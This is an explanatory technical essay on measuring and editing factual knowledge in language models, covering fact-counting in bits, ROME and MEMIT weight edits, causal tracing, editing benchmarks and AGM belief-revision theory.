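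These figures measure the facts that models list, which may be far fewer than the facts they have. The prompt itself suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for others. With more reasoning effort but the same weights, Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, and the number of entities for which it listed nothing fell from 90 to 15 out of 500. GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it was declining to answer, possibly because of safety training, which would make it harder to test whether a model still has facts about a person who has asked for them to be removed.

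Models also list things that aren't true. Giordano and Razniewski invented 100 entities, and GPT-5.4 made claims about 22 of them. In *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a random sample of claims, outside sources supported 68.4% and contradicted 1.2%, and the remaining 30.5% could be obscure knowledge or invention. Saeed and Razniewski caution that a fact's absence from an article is no evidence that the model lacks it. An open list can turn up facts that nobody thought to ask about, but each needs checking, and an empty list is weak evidence that the model knows nothing about the subject.

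### Counting facts in bits

So far every fact has counted as one, but some facts contain more information than others. A passport number takes more space to store than a choice between two pronouns. Information theory measures this in bits. A fact with *D* equally likely values carries log₂ *D* bits, so picking out one year from 32 equally likely years takes 5 bits, or the answers to five well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

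This also gives a way to measure partial knowledge. If a model assigns probability *p* to the right value, it has learned

$$\log_2 D + \log_2 p$$

bits of the fact. With 32 possible years, a model that gives the right one a probability of 1/32 has learned nothing. At a probability of 1/2 it has learned 4 of the 5 bits, and it has all 5 only when it is certain.

With real facts, nobody knows how many values were possible or how likely each one was. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem by inventing people. They defined a piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, and drew the values at random from 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study and 263 employers. Leaving the name aside, each person carries

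$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The biographies also state the city where each person works. This counts as one more fact if facts are triples, but it adds no bits because the employer determines the city. So counting in bits leaves out any fact that follows from the others, provided the model has learned the rule.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of up to half a billion parameters and found that they could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. In 2025, Morris and colleagues separated memorising from generalising and put the capacity of GPT-style models at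 about 3.6 bits per parameter.

A model may store information that it cannot use. In earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, models trained on only one wording of each biography could memorise the text but could answer almost no questions about it. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, such a model encodes the facts without knowing them.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reverses the calculation to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so it has to store the year, which takes about 9 bits if there are some 500 plausible years. Storing more such facts requires more parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, dropped 89 that proved ambiguous or wrong, and tested 93 models of known size on the rest. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase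 in parameters. Li used this relationship to estimate that GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6%, has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

The estimate depends on this fitted line, not on a count of bits. Even at 9 bits each, 1,400 answers total 12,600 bits, which would fit into 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The questions indicate size only because they sample all the rare facts that a model might have learned, so a developer who trained on them would spoil the measurement. Refusals also distort it. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from 892 billion parameters in version 4.5 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to later versions declining to answer more often. Li treats such figures as lower bounds.

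Li's data also suggest that a model's familiarity with an entity is a poor guide to whether it knows any one fact about it. For the most prominent entities, models correctly answered 73% of questions asking for a name but only 47% of those asking for a year. Even though the Space Needle is famous, a developer would have to test separately whether a model knows the year it opened.

### Nine right answers out of ten

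Suppose a developer asks a model which city the Space Needle is in, using ten wordings. The model answers "Seattle" nine times and "Portland" once. Whether it counts as having the fact depends on how many correct answers the test requires.

| Standard | Does the model have the fact? |
|---|---|
| One correct wording (LAMA) | Yes, if the test uses one of the nine |
| Every wording correct | No |
| Encoding (Calderon and colleagues) | Very likely, but the test would supply the source text |
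| Knowing (Calderon and colleagues) | Undecided. Two wordings picked at random from the ten would both succeed 80% of the time, and the model would still have to pass two reverse questions |
| True belief with everything that follows | No, if "Portland" counts as a belief, because it contradicts "Seattle" |
| Probable knowledge of the fact and its relevant consequences | Probably, if the model also gets facts such as the state right |
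| Justified belief, or belief from a process that aims at the truth | Undecided, because the answers don't reveal the reason or the cause |
| Presence in a store of knowledge | Yes, if the store is whatever the model says, but then it also knows that the tower is in Portland |
| Ranking (Gekhman and colleagues) | To a degree of 0.975, if "Seattle" beats every rival in nine wordings and three of four rivals in the tenth. The knowledge isn't perfect by this score, though it could be by an internal one |
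| Stability (Shi and colleagues) | No verdict, only an indication of whether the right answers will survive further changes to the question |
| Open listing (Giordano and Razniewski) | Yes, if the location appears in the model's list |
| Bits | 4.7 out of 5, if 32 cities were equally likely and the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 1 in nine wordings and 1/8 in the tenth |

A strict standard is risky when the aim is removal. If the developer counts the fact as present only when all ten wordings succeed, this model counts as lacking the fact before any unlearning, and a method that did nothing would pass. To claim a removal, the developer must count the fact as present if any wording retrieves it (worst-case scoring over rewordings).

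When editing a model, it makes sense to use different standards for the old fact and the new one. One wording is enough to show that the model has an old answer to replace, but the new answer should hold in every wording. Still, if the original model answered "Seattle" in nine of ten wordings, an edited model that answers "Paris" in nine is just as consistent. Readers can make this comparison only if the developer asks the same ten questions before and after the edit and reports both counts.

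## Changing a single triple

After confirming that a model gives Seattle as the Space Needle's location, a developer can try to change that answer to Paris. The best-known methods, called locate-and-edit, find the layers that matter most for recalling facts, then compute a small change to the weights there. The standard example is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 and soon extended to thousands of simultaneous edits in MEMIT.

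### How ROME moves the Space Needle

Each layer of a GPT model has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module processes each token on its own. Both add their output to the token's running vector. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector.

Causal tracing estimates which of these steps a fact depends on. It runs the model in three ways on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

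1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the tokens of the subject, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and lets the computation continue.

The effect of that vector is

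$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one vector restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Restoring the model's original activations at each token and layer in turn produces a map of where restoring them raises that probability again.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. On average, noise reduced the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers at the subject's last token raised it to 15.0%, with the strongest effect around layer 17. Restoring the attention outputs at the same token added only 1.6 points. They concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its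 full name. There were exceptions, such as Windows Media Player, for which the decisive token was "Windows".

A feed-forward module contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's vector into a longer vector *k*. The second, *W*, turns *k* into the module's output, *v* = *Wk*. Meng and colleagues interpret *W* as a store in which *k* is a key and *v* is its value. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an older interpretation, in which every neuron has its own key and value. The store has a fixed number of entries under the older interpretation, whereas any vector can be a key under ROME's.

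ROME adds one new pair to this store. The key comes from the subject:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here *s* is "Space Needle", each *x*ⱼ is a short random text placed in front of it, and *k*(·) is the key at the subject's last token in the chosen layer. Averaging over *N* texts makes the key less dependent on context. The formula does not include the relation, "located in".

The relation enters with the value. ROME searches for an output vector that would make the model answer "Paris":

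$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\left[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_v(\text{Paris} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D\big(P_v(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)\right]$$

*P* gives the original model's probabilities, and *P*ᵥ gives them when *v* replaces the module's output at the subject's last token. The prompt *p* is the sentence about the tower's location, and *p*′ is "Space Needle is a". *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's continuation of *p*′ has moved from the original. This term, weighted by λ, is meant to preserve the model's information that the Space Needle is a tower.

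So far, no weights have changed. ROME now replaces *W* with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The difference *v*∗ − *Wk*∗ is ROME's target output minus the layer's current output. *C* is *KKᵀ*, where the columns of *K* are keys already in use. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. *C*⁻¹ is the inverse of *C*, the superscript *T* turns a column of numbers into a row, and the denominator is a single number that scales the change. The method is called rank-one editing because the change is one column multiplied by one row.

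The formula solves a least-squares problem. ROME makes *ŴK* as close as possible to *V*, which holds the values for the existing keys, while requiring *Ŵk*∗ to equal *v*∗ exactly. On GPT-2 XL, an edit takes about two seconds.

The calculation can go wrong. Benz and colleagues edited a model to say that China is in Antarctica, using a prompt that began with the one-token subject "China". The weight change was about a thousand times larger than normal, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. A corrected version called R-ROME avoids this problem by using the averaged key throughout the formula.

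### One key for every fact about the subject

Multiplying the new matrix by any other key *k* shows which prompts the edit affects:

$$\hat W k = Wk + \beta\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \beta = \frac{k^{T}C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

A prompt with β = 1 receives the full change, and one with β = 0 receives none. Ideally, β would be near 1 for every mention of the tower and near 0 for everything else.

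Yan and colleagues measured a normalised form of this similarity in Llama 2. Renaming the subject usually reduced it from 1 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. This helps explain why an edit to "Slovenia" can fail on "Republic of Slovenia". Unrelated entities, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, could also have overlapping keys, so an edit to one may affect the other. Yan and colleagues add that ROME inserts a new value that outweighs the old one, rather than deleting the old one.

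An example from Benz and colleagues fits this account. GPT-2 XL outputs South Africa as Elon Musk's birthplace, and "South" becomes its leading candidate at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" becomes the leading candidate as early as layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

Questions about the tower's height or opening year also contain the name "Space Needle", so their keys are close to *k*∗ and β is close to 1. ROME's unit of editing is therefore the subject's key, which all facts about the tower share. Whether the model can still recall the height after the edit to Paris depends on whether later layers can extract it from the new value. The only explicit protection is the "Space Needle is a" term, and it doesn't always work. After Meng and colleagues assigned the video game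 Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described it as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The shared key causes more trouble when a developer wants to change several facts about the tower. MEMIT edits a whole batch at once, with the formula

$$\hat W = W + (V_* - WK_*)\,K_*^{T}\,(C + K_*K_*^{T})^{-1}$$

The columns of *K*∗ and *V*∗ are the keys and values of all the edits in the batch, and *C* again stands for existing knowledge. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. If two edits have the same key but different values, no matrix can satisfy both, because a matrix gives only one output for each input. The formula then moves the output towards the average of the two values.

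In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) assigned 100 triples with different relations either to 100 different people or all to one John Smith. Across four models, MEMIT succeeded on 99% to 100% of the edits when the people were different, but on only 27% to 38% when every edit was about John Smith. The decline began with a batch of two edits. Ordinary further training did about equally well in both conditions, so the John Smith facts weren't harder to teach.

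The wording changed the size of the conflict. In "John Smith's doctoral advisor is", nothing comes before the subject, so every edit about the same person had the same key. In "The name of the doctoral advisor of John Smith is", the relation comes first and affects the key. The average distance between keys rose from 0 to 10.5, compared with about 26 for different people, and success improved as the distance grew. The same triples can therefore be more or less compatible depending on the sentence used to edit them.

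Dong and colleagues address this by searching for one value that gives all the new answers about a subject together. This raised success on the 100 John Smith edits to between 51% and 71%. In effect, the training unit becomes a group of facts about one entity.

Making the edits one after another doesn't avoid the problem. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025, *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*) compared sequences whose first and last edits had the same subject with sequences where the subjects differed. The first edit scored much lower by the end when the subject was shared. This follows from ROME's formula, which makes the layer return the latest value for the key and has no term protecting the earlier edit. Of the six methods they tested, ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET lost the most when edits shared a subject. The other three were less sensitive, but were also weaker editors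 in general.

Benchmarks had mostly hidden the conflict because they contained few records about the same subject. CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has an average of 1.1 records per subject, while a dataset that Duan and colleagues built has 4.9.

An edit can also remove facts that it was not meant to change. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, edited GPT-J with five methods and checked nearby facts that should have stayed the same, such as a player's nationality after a change of team. On average, the model lost 65% of these facts after an edit. It lost facts more often when their keys were closer to the edited key, but this is a correlation, and other features of the facts may contribute.

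The highest rate, 71%, came from AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect existing knowledge. It allows only weight changes that leave the outputs for a large sample of existing keys unchanged. This can't protect a fact that has the same key as the edited fact, because the layer would have to both change and keep its output for that key.

### Direction, entity and relation

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME needs a separate edit for each direction of a fact. This is because a sentence that starts from Seattle makes the model look up a different key (the reversal curse is the same problem in ordinary training). The triple doesn't fully specify the second edit, since moving the tower to Paris doesn't determine which landmark Seattle should have instead.

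Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, asked whether it matters if a triple is edited through its entity or its relation. In principle, both should change the same piece of knowledge. They edited triples both ways and scored each edit from both perspectives. These are the success rates for ROME, with the rates on reworded prompts in brackets.

| Model and route of the edit | Scored through the entity | Scored through the relation |
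|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, through the entity | 99.9% (96.6%) | 96.1% (74.5%) |
| GPT-2 XL, through the relation | 27.9% (28.1%) | 100.0% (84.5%) |
| GPT-J, through the entity | 100.0% (99.5%) | 91.4% (74.5%) |
| GPT-J, through the relation | 31.0% (31.9%) | 100.0% (96.0%) |

Edits through the entity mostly carried over to the relation, though less reliably on reworded prompts. Edits through the relation rarely carried over to the entity. Wei and colleagues also traced 1,207 statements after adding noise to the words for the relation instead of the subject. This time attention mattered as well as the feed-forward modules, and the important feed-forward layers were higher in the model.

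They conclude that models store entities and relations separately. Their results show that one triple is not one editable unit for ROME, but are weaker evidence about storage, because an edit can succeed even in a place where the model doesn't store the fact.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Hase and colleagues found that edits generally did not work better at layers where tracing showed a larger effect. They traced the important layers for each of 652 facts that GPT-J got right, then tried ROME at nine different layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero in most layers. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

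This result is partly due to how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same when they scored the edits on paraphrases and neighbouring facts. They also tried several editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was almost no use even for erasure, where knowing a fact's location should help most.

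They explain this with the hypothesis that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Meng and colleagues had found that edits generalised best in the same middle layers that tracing picked out. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, because Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared fact by fact. Tracing can identify a good region of a model to edit without locating any particular fact. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens.

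Later studies of averages give mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing success across layers in two models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, and found a correlation of 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, edits work better at the layers and words with larger tracing effects.

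Editing the same layer for every fact may work better than choosing the layer by tracing. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried R-ROME in every layer and found that one layer per model usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. The gap was largest on a dataset of biographies, where Gemma 3 scored 0.93 with the best layer for each fact, 0.85 with the best fixed layer and 0.68 with the layer chosen by tracing. Tracing still beat choosing a layer at random. Datta and colleagues also propose a faster, gradient-based way to choose the layer, but on GPT-2 XL its overall score was only about 2% higher than tracing's.

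The location that tracing reports also depends on what the tester counts as the fact. Benz and colleagues traced "The Space Needle is located in downtown" to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL and "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" to layer 14. They traced three sentences about the Eiffel Tower to layers 12, 16 and 20. These are single examples, not a systematic test. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and descriptions of rules to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, but instances of the same rules to layers 13 to 15. Further training can also change the location. In *Moir* (2026), the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after Qwen3 was trained to follow instructions.

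Researchers still choose which layers to edit by tracing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, edits layers 3 to 10 of a small Gemma model, chosen this way. Tracing is a reasonable starting point for a model, but a trace of a fact about the Space Needle is poor evidence that a developer has found the weights to change.

### What the standard scores count

Each CounterFact record contains one false statement to teach, two rewordings and ten sentences about neighbouring subjects. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its rewordings include "Gazi University is headquartered in", and its neighbours are other organisations based in Ankara. The dataset supports three main scores:

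- Efficacy is the share of edited sentences for which the new answer is more probable than the old one.
- The paraphrase score applies the same test to the rewordings.
- Specificity is the share of neighbouring sentences for which the true answer is still more probable than the new one.

Meng and colleagues combine the efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% for efficacy, 99.1% for paraphrases and 78.9% for specificity, or 91.5% overall. The unedited model's specificity was 83.0%, so the edits lowered it by about 4 points.

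The three scores have different units, even though they describe the same edit.

| Score | Target unit | Training unit | Test unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | One sentence about the tower | The subject's key, with a value fitted to that sentence | The same sentence |
| Paraphrase | The triple in every wording | The same key and value, with no rewording in training | One reworded sentence |
| Specificity | Everything outside the triple | The sample of existing keys, plus the "Space Needle is a" prompt | One sentence about another subject with the same relation and old answer |

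Studies also use these names for different calculations. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 30% and lowers "Seattle" to 20%, but the most likely next word is "the", at 35%. The edit succeeds by the CounterFact rule. On zsRE, another common benchmark, Meng and colleagues require the new answer to be the most likely next word, so the edit would fail. Hase and colleagues measure the gain in probability as a share of the largest possible gain, which is 0.29 here.

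Specificity needs the most care because an edit that changes nothing is perfectly specific. In the John Smith experiment, MEMIT's specificity was 98% to 100% when most of its edits failed, and only 82% to 93% when the edits were about different people and nearly all of them succeeded.

The neighbouring sentences are also always about other subjects, whose keys come from other names. For the Space Needle, they would not cover the tower's height, which depends on the key that ROME has just rewritten, or the local time there, which should change. An edit could score 100% on all three measures and still get both the height and the time wrong.

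## Working out what else an edit should change

The triple (Space Needle, located in, Paris) doesn't include the tower's height or local time, so a developer who wants to score an edited model's answers about them first has to decide which answers are right. Philosophers and computer scientists have long studied this problem as belief revision, the theory of how a rational reasoner should change existing beliefs on accepting a new one.

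### Stated beliefs and everything that follows from them

The dominant theory, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM represents beliefs as sentences in a formal language. If *A* is a collection of sentences, Cn(*A*) is its deductive closure, meaning *A* plus all its logical consequences. A belief set is a collection *K* that already contains all its own consequences:

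$$K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$$

A belief base, by contrast, lists only the beliefs that someone holds in their own right. Suppose a base has these three entries:

- *a*: The Space Needle is in Seattle.
- *b*: Seattle is in Washington state.
- *c*: Anything in a city is also in the state that contains the city.

In the base, the tower's location is one of three items, and a developer can delete it without touching the others. The belief set also contains "The Space Needle is in Washington state", along with infinitely many sentences that people would rarely state. One of them is "Either the Space Needle is in Seattle or Seattle is not in Washington state", which follows from *a* alone. Together with *b*, this sentence implies *a*, so a developer who deletes *a* from the belief set must also delete either *b* or this sentence. The same argument works with any other belief in place of *b*, so no item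 in a belief set can be deleted on its own.

A base seems closer to the lists of triples that editing researchers use, but the outcome of a change then depends on how the list is written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people who hold the same beliefs about a vote in parliament for different reasons. Similarly, suppose one model's base contains "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The Space Needle is on Pacific Time", while another's contains "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The Space Needle is on Pacific Time if and only if it is in Seattle". The two bases have the same closure, so a tester who asked only what each model believes could not tell them apart. If both bases are then revised to include "The Space Needle is not in Seattle", the first still places the tower on Pacific Time, but the second implies that it is not.

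### What AGM requires of an edit

AGM revises a belief set in two steps. To add *p*, here "The Space Needle is in Paris", the reasoner first removes whatever implies that *p* is false, then adds *p* and all the new consequences:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The first step usually involves a choice. The old beliefs that the tower is in Seattle and that no building stands in two cities at once together rule out Paris, and giving up either one would make room for *p*. AGM leaves the choice to a selection function, which picks out what is most worth keeping. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that general laws outrank single facts. On that ranking, the reasoner gives up the belief that the tower is in Seattle and keeps the rule about buildings.

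The result has to satisfy six conditions, some of which resemble the standard editing scores. Success, much like efficacy, requires the result to include the new belief. Extensionality, which resembles the paraphrase score, requires logically equivalent inputs to have the same effect. Closure requires the result to include all its consequences, and Consistency forbids contradictions. The other two, Inclusion and Vacuity, limit how much else can change, but not when the new belief contradicts an old one, as it does when the tower moves to Paris.

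The six conditions therefore don't guarantee locality. A reasoner who responded to every contradiction by keeping only the new belief and its consequences would satisfy all of them. So would a model that learned that the tower is in Paris and forgot everything else it knew. Later theorists protected unrelated beliefs by dividing the belief set into parts that share no elementary sentences, and allowing changes only in the parts that the new belief involves. Which beliefs count as unrelated then depends on which sentences the tester treats as elementary.

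Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that we can test our beliefs against experience only as a body, not one at a time. When experience conflicts with them, we have much latitude in choosing which to change. Quine concluded that "even in taking the statement as unit we have drawn our grid too finely". Quine and Joseph Ullian later described this body as a web of belief, in which core beliefs such as the laws of logic are harder to overturn than peripheral ones. One peripheral belief in the 1951 paper is that there are brick houses on Elm Street. The belief about where the Space Needle is located is similar, and most people would revise it along with a few related statements and leave the rest alone. An edit request specifies which statement must change, but not which related statements should change with it.

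### Why nobody can simply list the consequences

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 open problems, several of which concern what a single edit contains. Its example of missing context is an edit that pairs the prompt "The Space Needle is in" with the answer "London". The edit includes no source, evidence or surrounding conversation to show what the claim means.

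Among other things, it leaves out whether the world has changed or the old belief was wrong. Belief revision theorists call the first case an update and the second a revision. For an edit to Paris, the difference affects facts about the tower's past:

| Fact about the tower | Update: it moved to Paris last year | Revision: it was always in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Country today | France | France |
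| Local time today | Paris time | Paris time |
| Height | 605 feet, if the move left it intact | 605 feet |
| City in 1990 | Seattle | Paris |
| Built for the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle | Still true | In doubt |

Even with the context filled in, an edit can fit many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, so it is unclear what probability an edited model should give to "American" as Obama's nationality. Edits that deny a fact have this problem more often. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address is unspecified, and so is the Space Needle's city if the edit is "The Space Needle is not in Seattle."

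The right conclusions to draw from an edit also depend on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues explain this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple is evidence for it. If you have seen every object in the world but one, and all the ravens were black, learning that the last object is a green apple proves the claim, but if billions of objects remain unseen, the apple is almost no evidence. Two people can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same observation, and so could two models from the same edit. A benchmark with one answer key for all models doesn't account for this. In 2024, Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had taken a model's background beliefs into account.

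Many consequences are also only probable. Suppose a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. This should change its estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous, but few annotators could say by how much, and experts might reasonably disagree. Averaging their answers doesn't always help, because if half of them said 5% and half said 60%, the average would be 32.5%, which none of them believed.

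Some facts are too vague to have definite consequences. One dataset used in editing research marks "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true, although people disagree about what it means. CounterFact gives "actor" as the answer to a prompt about Tom Hanks's profession, while a Google search lists 13 professions for him. An edit that replaces "actor" with "director" might mean that Hanks has stopped acting, or only that he also directs.

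### Whether a model has one set of beliefs

All of this assumes that a model has beliefs to revise. It may instead imitate the many people who wrote its training text, in which case an edit made without context doesn't specify whose beliefs should change. Or it may be more like a database, which has no aim of its own to be consistent. In the companion paper *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a belief is a state whose purpose is to be true. The purpose of the internal states of a model trained only to predict text is to match the text, so they aren't beliefs even when they represent the world accurately. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give those states the purpose of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues hold that they can then become beliefs, subject to norms of coherence.

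Some evidence suggests that strong models behave as if they had stable beliefs, at least on narrow questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated a model's belief about a yes-or-no question as a single hidden number between 0 and 1. They chose 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they requested 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred the hidden number from some outputs and used it to predict others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable.

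These results make it reasonable to talk about what a strong model believes on a given question. But Smolin and Wilder put the evidence for each case in the prompt and didn't edit any weights, so their study doesn't show that changing one belief would change the beliefs that depend on it. They also found that a model's belief can shift while it reasons, so a developer testing an edit may get different results from the model's immediate answer and its answer after reasoning.

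The strength of a belief is also hard to edit, because a model can express it in two ways. It can give "Paris" a probability of 80%, or it can give a probability near 100% to the sentence "Paris, I am 80% sure". Hase and colleagues point out that an edit that raises the probability of "Paris" to 95% may leave the model's stated confidence unchanged.

### Comparing an edited model with an ideal reasoner

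Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the correct consequences of every edit. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, covering ten relations, and arranged the relations in five pairs so that one made the other more or less likely. For example, where people studied affected their occupation, and where they were born affected their citizenship. They call the first fact in each pair upstream and the second downstream. About 20% of the facts depended on a known upstream fact.

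They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from these facts. Each fact appeared ten times, with deliberate noise: at least six sentences gave the correct answer and the rest gave other answers. The corpus also included sentences with "and", "or", "not", "true" and "false". A model with 83 million parameters memorised more than 90% of the facts after training from scratch on this corpus.

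The standard of comparison was a Bayesian reasoner, which computes probabilities by counting how often the corpus supports each answer. To predict an occupation, it considers every school that the person might have attended:

$$P(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; P(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

An edit counts as new evidence, with just enough weight to make the new answer at least 95% probable. Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that someone attended a school of architecture. If 80% of that school's graduates are architects, compared with 2% of graduates of other schools, the probability that this person is an architect becomes 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 76%.

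Hase and colleagues edited the language model using LoRA restricted to rank-one changes in the feed-forward modules, a method very similar to ROME. In one of the 5,000 test cases, they changed where Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. By the rules of the artificial world, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but didn't change the occupation. The table shows how often the model's answers agreed with those of the Bayesian reasoner before and after the edits.

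| Fact tested | All edits | Edits that should change the downstream answer |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| Another fact about the same subject, possibly downstream | 93% → 76% | 97% → 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 92% → 91% | 91% → 90% |
| Another relation for another subject | 92% → 92% | 98% → 98% |

The model gave the right downstream answer only 1% of the time when that answer should have changed. On these downstream facts, the average gap between its probabilities and the reasoner's rose from 0.34 to 0.59, while on the edited facts it fell from 0.20 to 0.04. Editing a fact also did not make the model rate a statement of that fact as true. After the Coates edit, it completed the sentence about Coates's education with "San Salvador University" but still did not rate the full sentence as true.

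Whether the 1% is a failure depends on the choice of unit. A tester who treated each triple as a separate fact would want Coates's occupation to stay the same, and would count the unchanged answer as good locality. The scores on other subjects barely moved, which would support that verdict. Only a tester who counted a fact together with its consequences would see a problem.

The 1% figure may not hold for editing in general, because Hase and colleagues tested only one small model, one editing method and one kind of Bayesian reasoner. They acknowledge that the model lacked basic logical abilities that larger ones have. The corpus also stated each occupation directly, so the model could have memorised it without learning how occupations depend on education. In that case, like the model whose base lists Pacific Time as a separate belief, it would have had no rule for updating occupation when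 education was edited.

The reasoner's answers are also correct only under the rules of its world. It predicts Coates's occupation from education alone, however often the corpus describes Coates as a producer. A person who had read many times that Coates was a producer could reasonably still believe it after a correction about the university. Moving a tower to Paris changes its time zone, but many real dependencies are looser than that.

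Hase and colleagues also doubt that the usual editing procedure could make a model revise its beliefs rationally. The procedure trains the model for a few more steps to predict a particular word, and nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to revise its other beliefs when it learns a new one. They mention one sign to the contrary, that models in training sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable.

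### Revising beliefs in the prompt

Models also make mistakes when the beliefs are written out in front of them. *AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tested seven models on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems in which new information could contradict what came before. All the models did well on Success (accepting the new information) and Consistency (avoiding contradictions), but they systematically changed more than they needed to and gave up unrelated beliefs.

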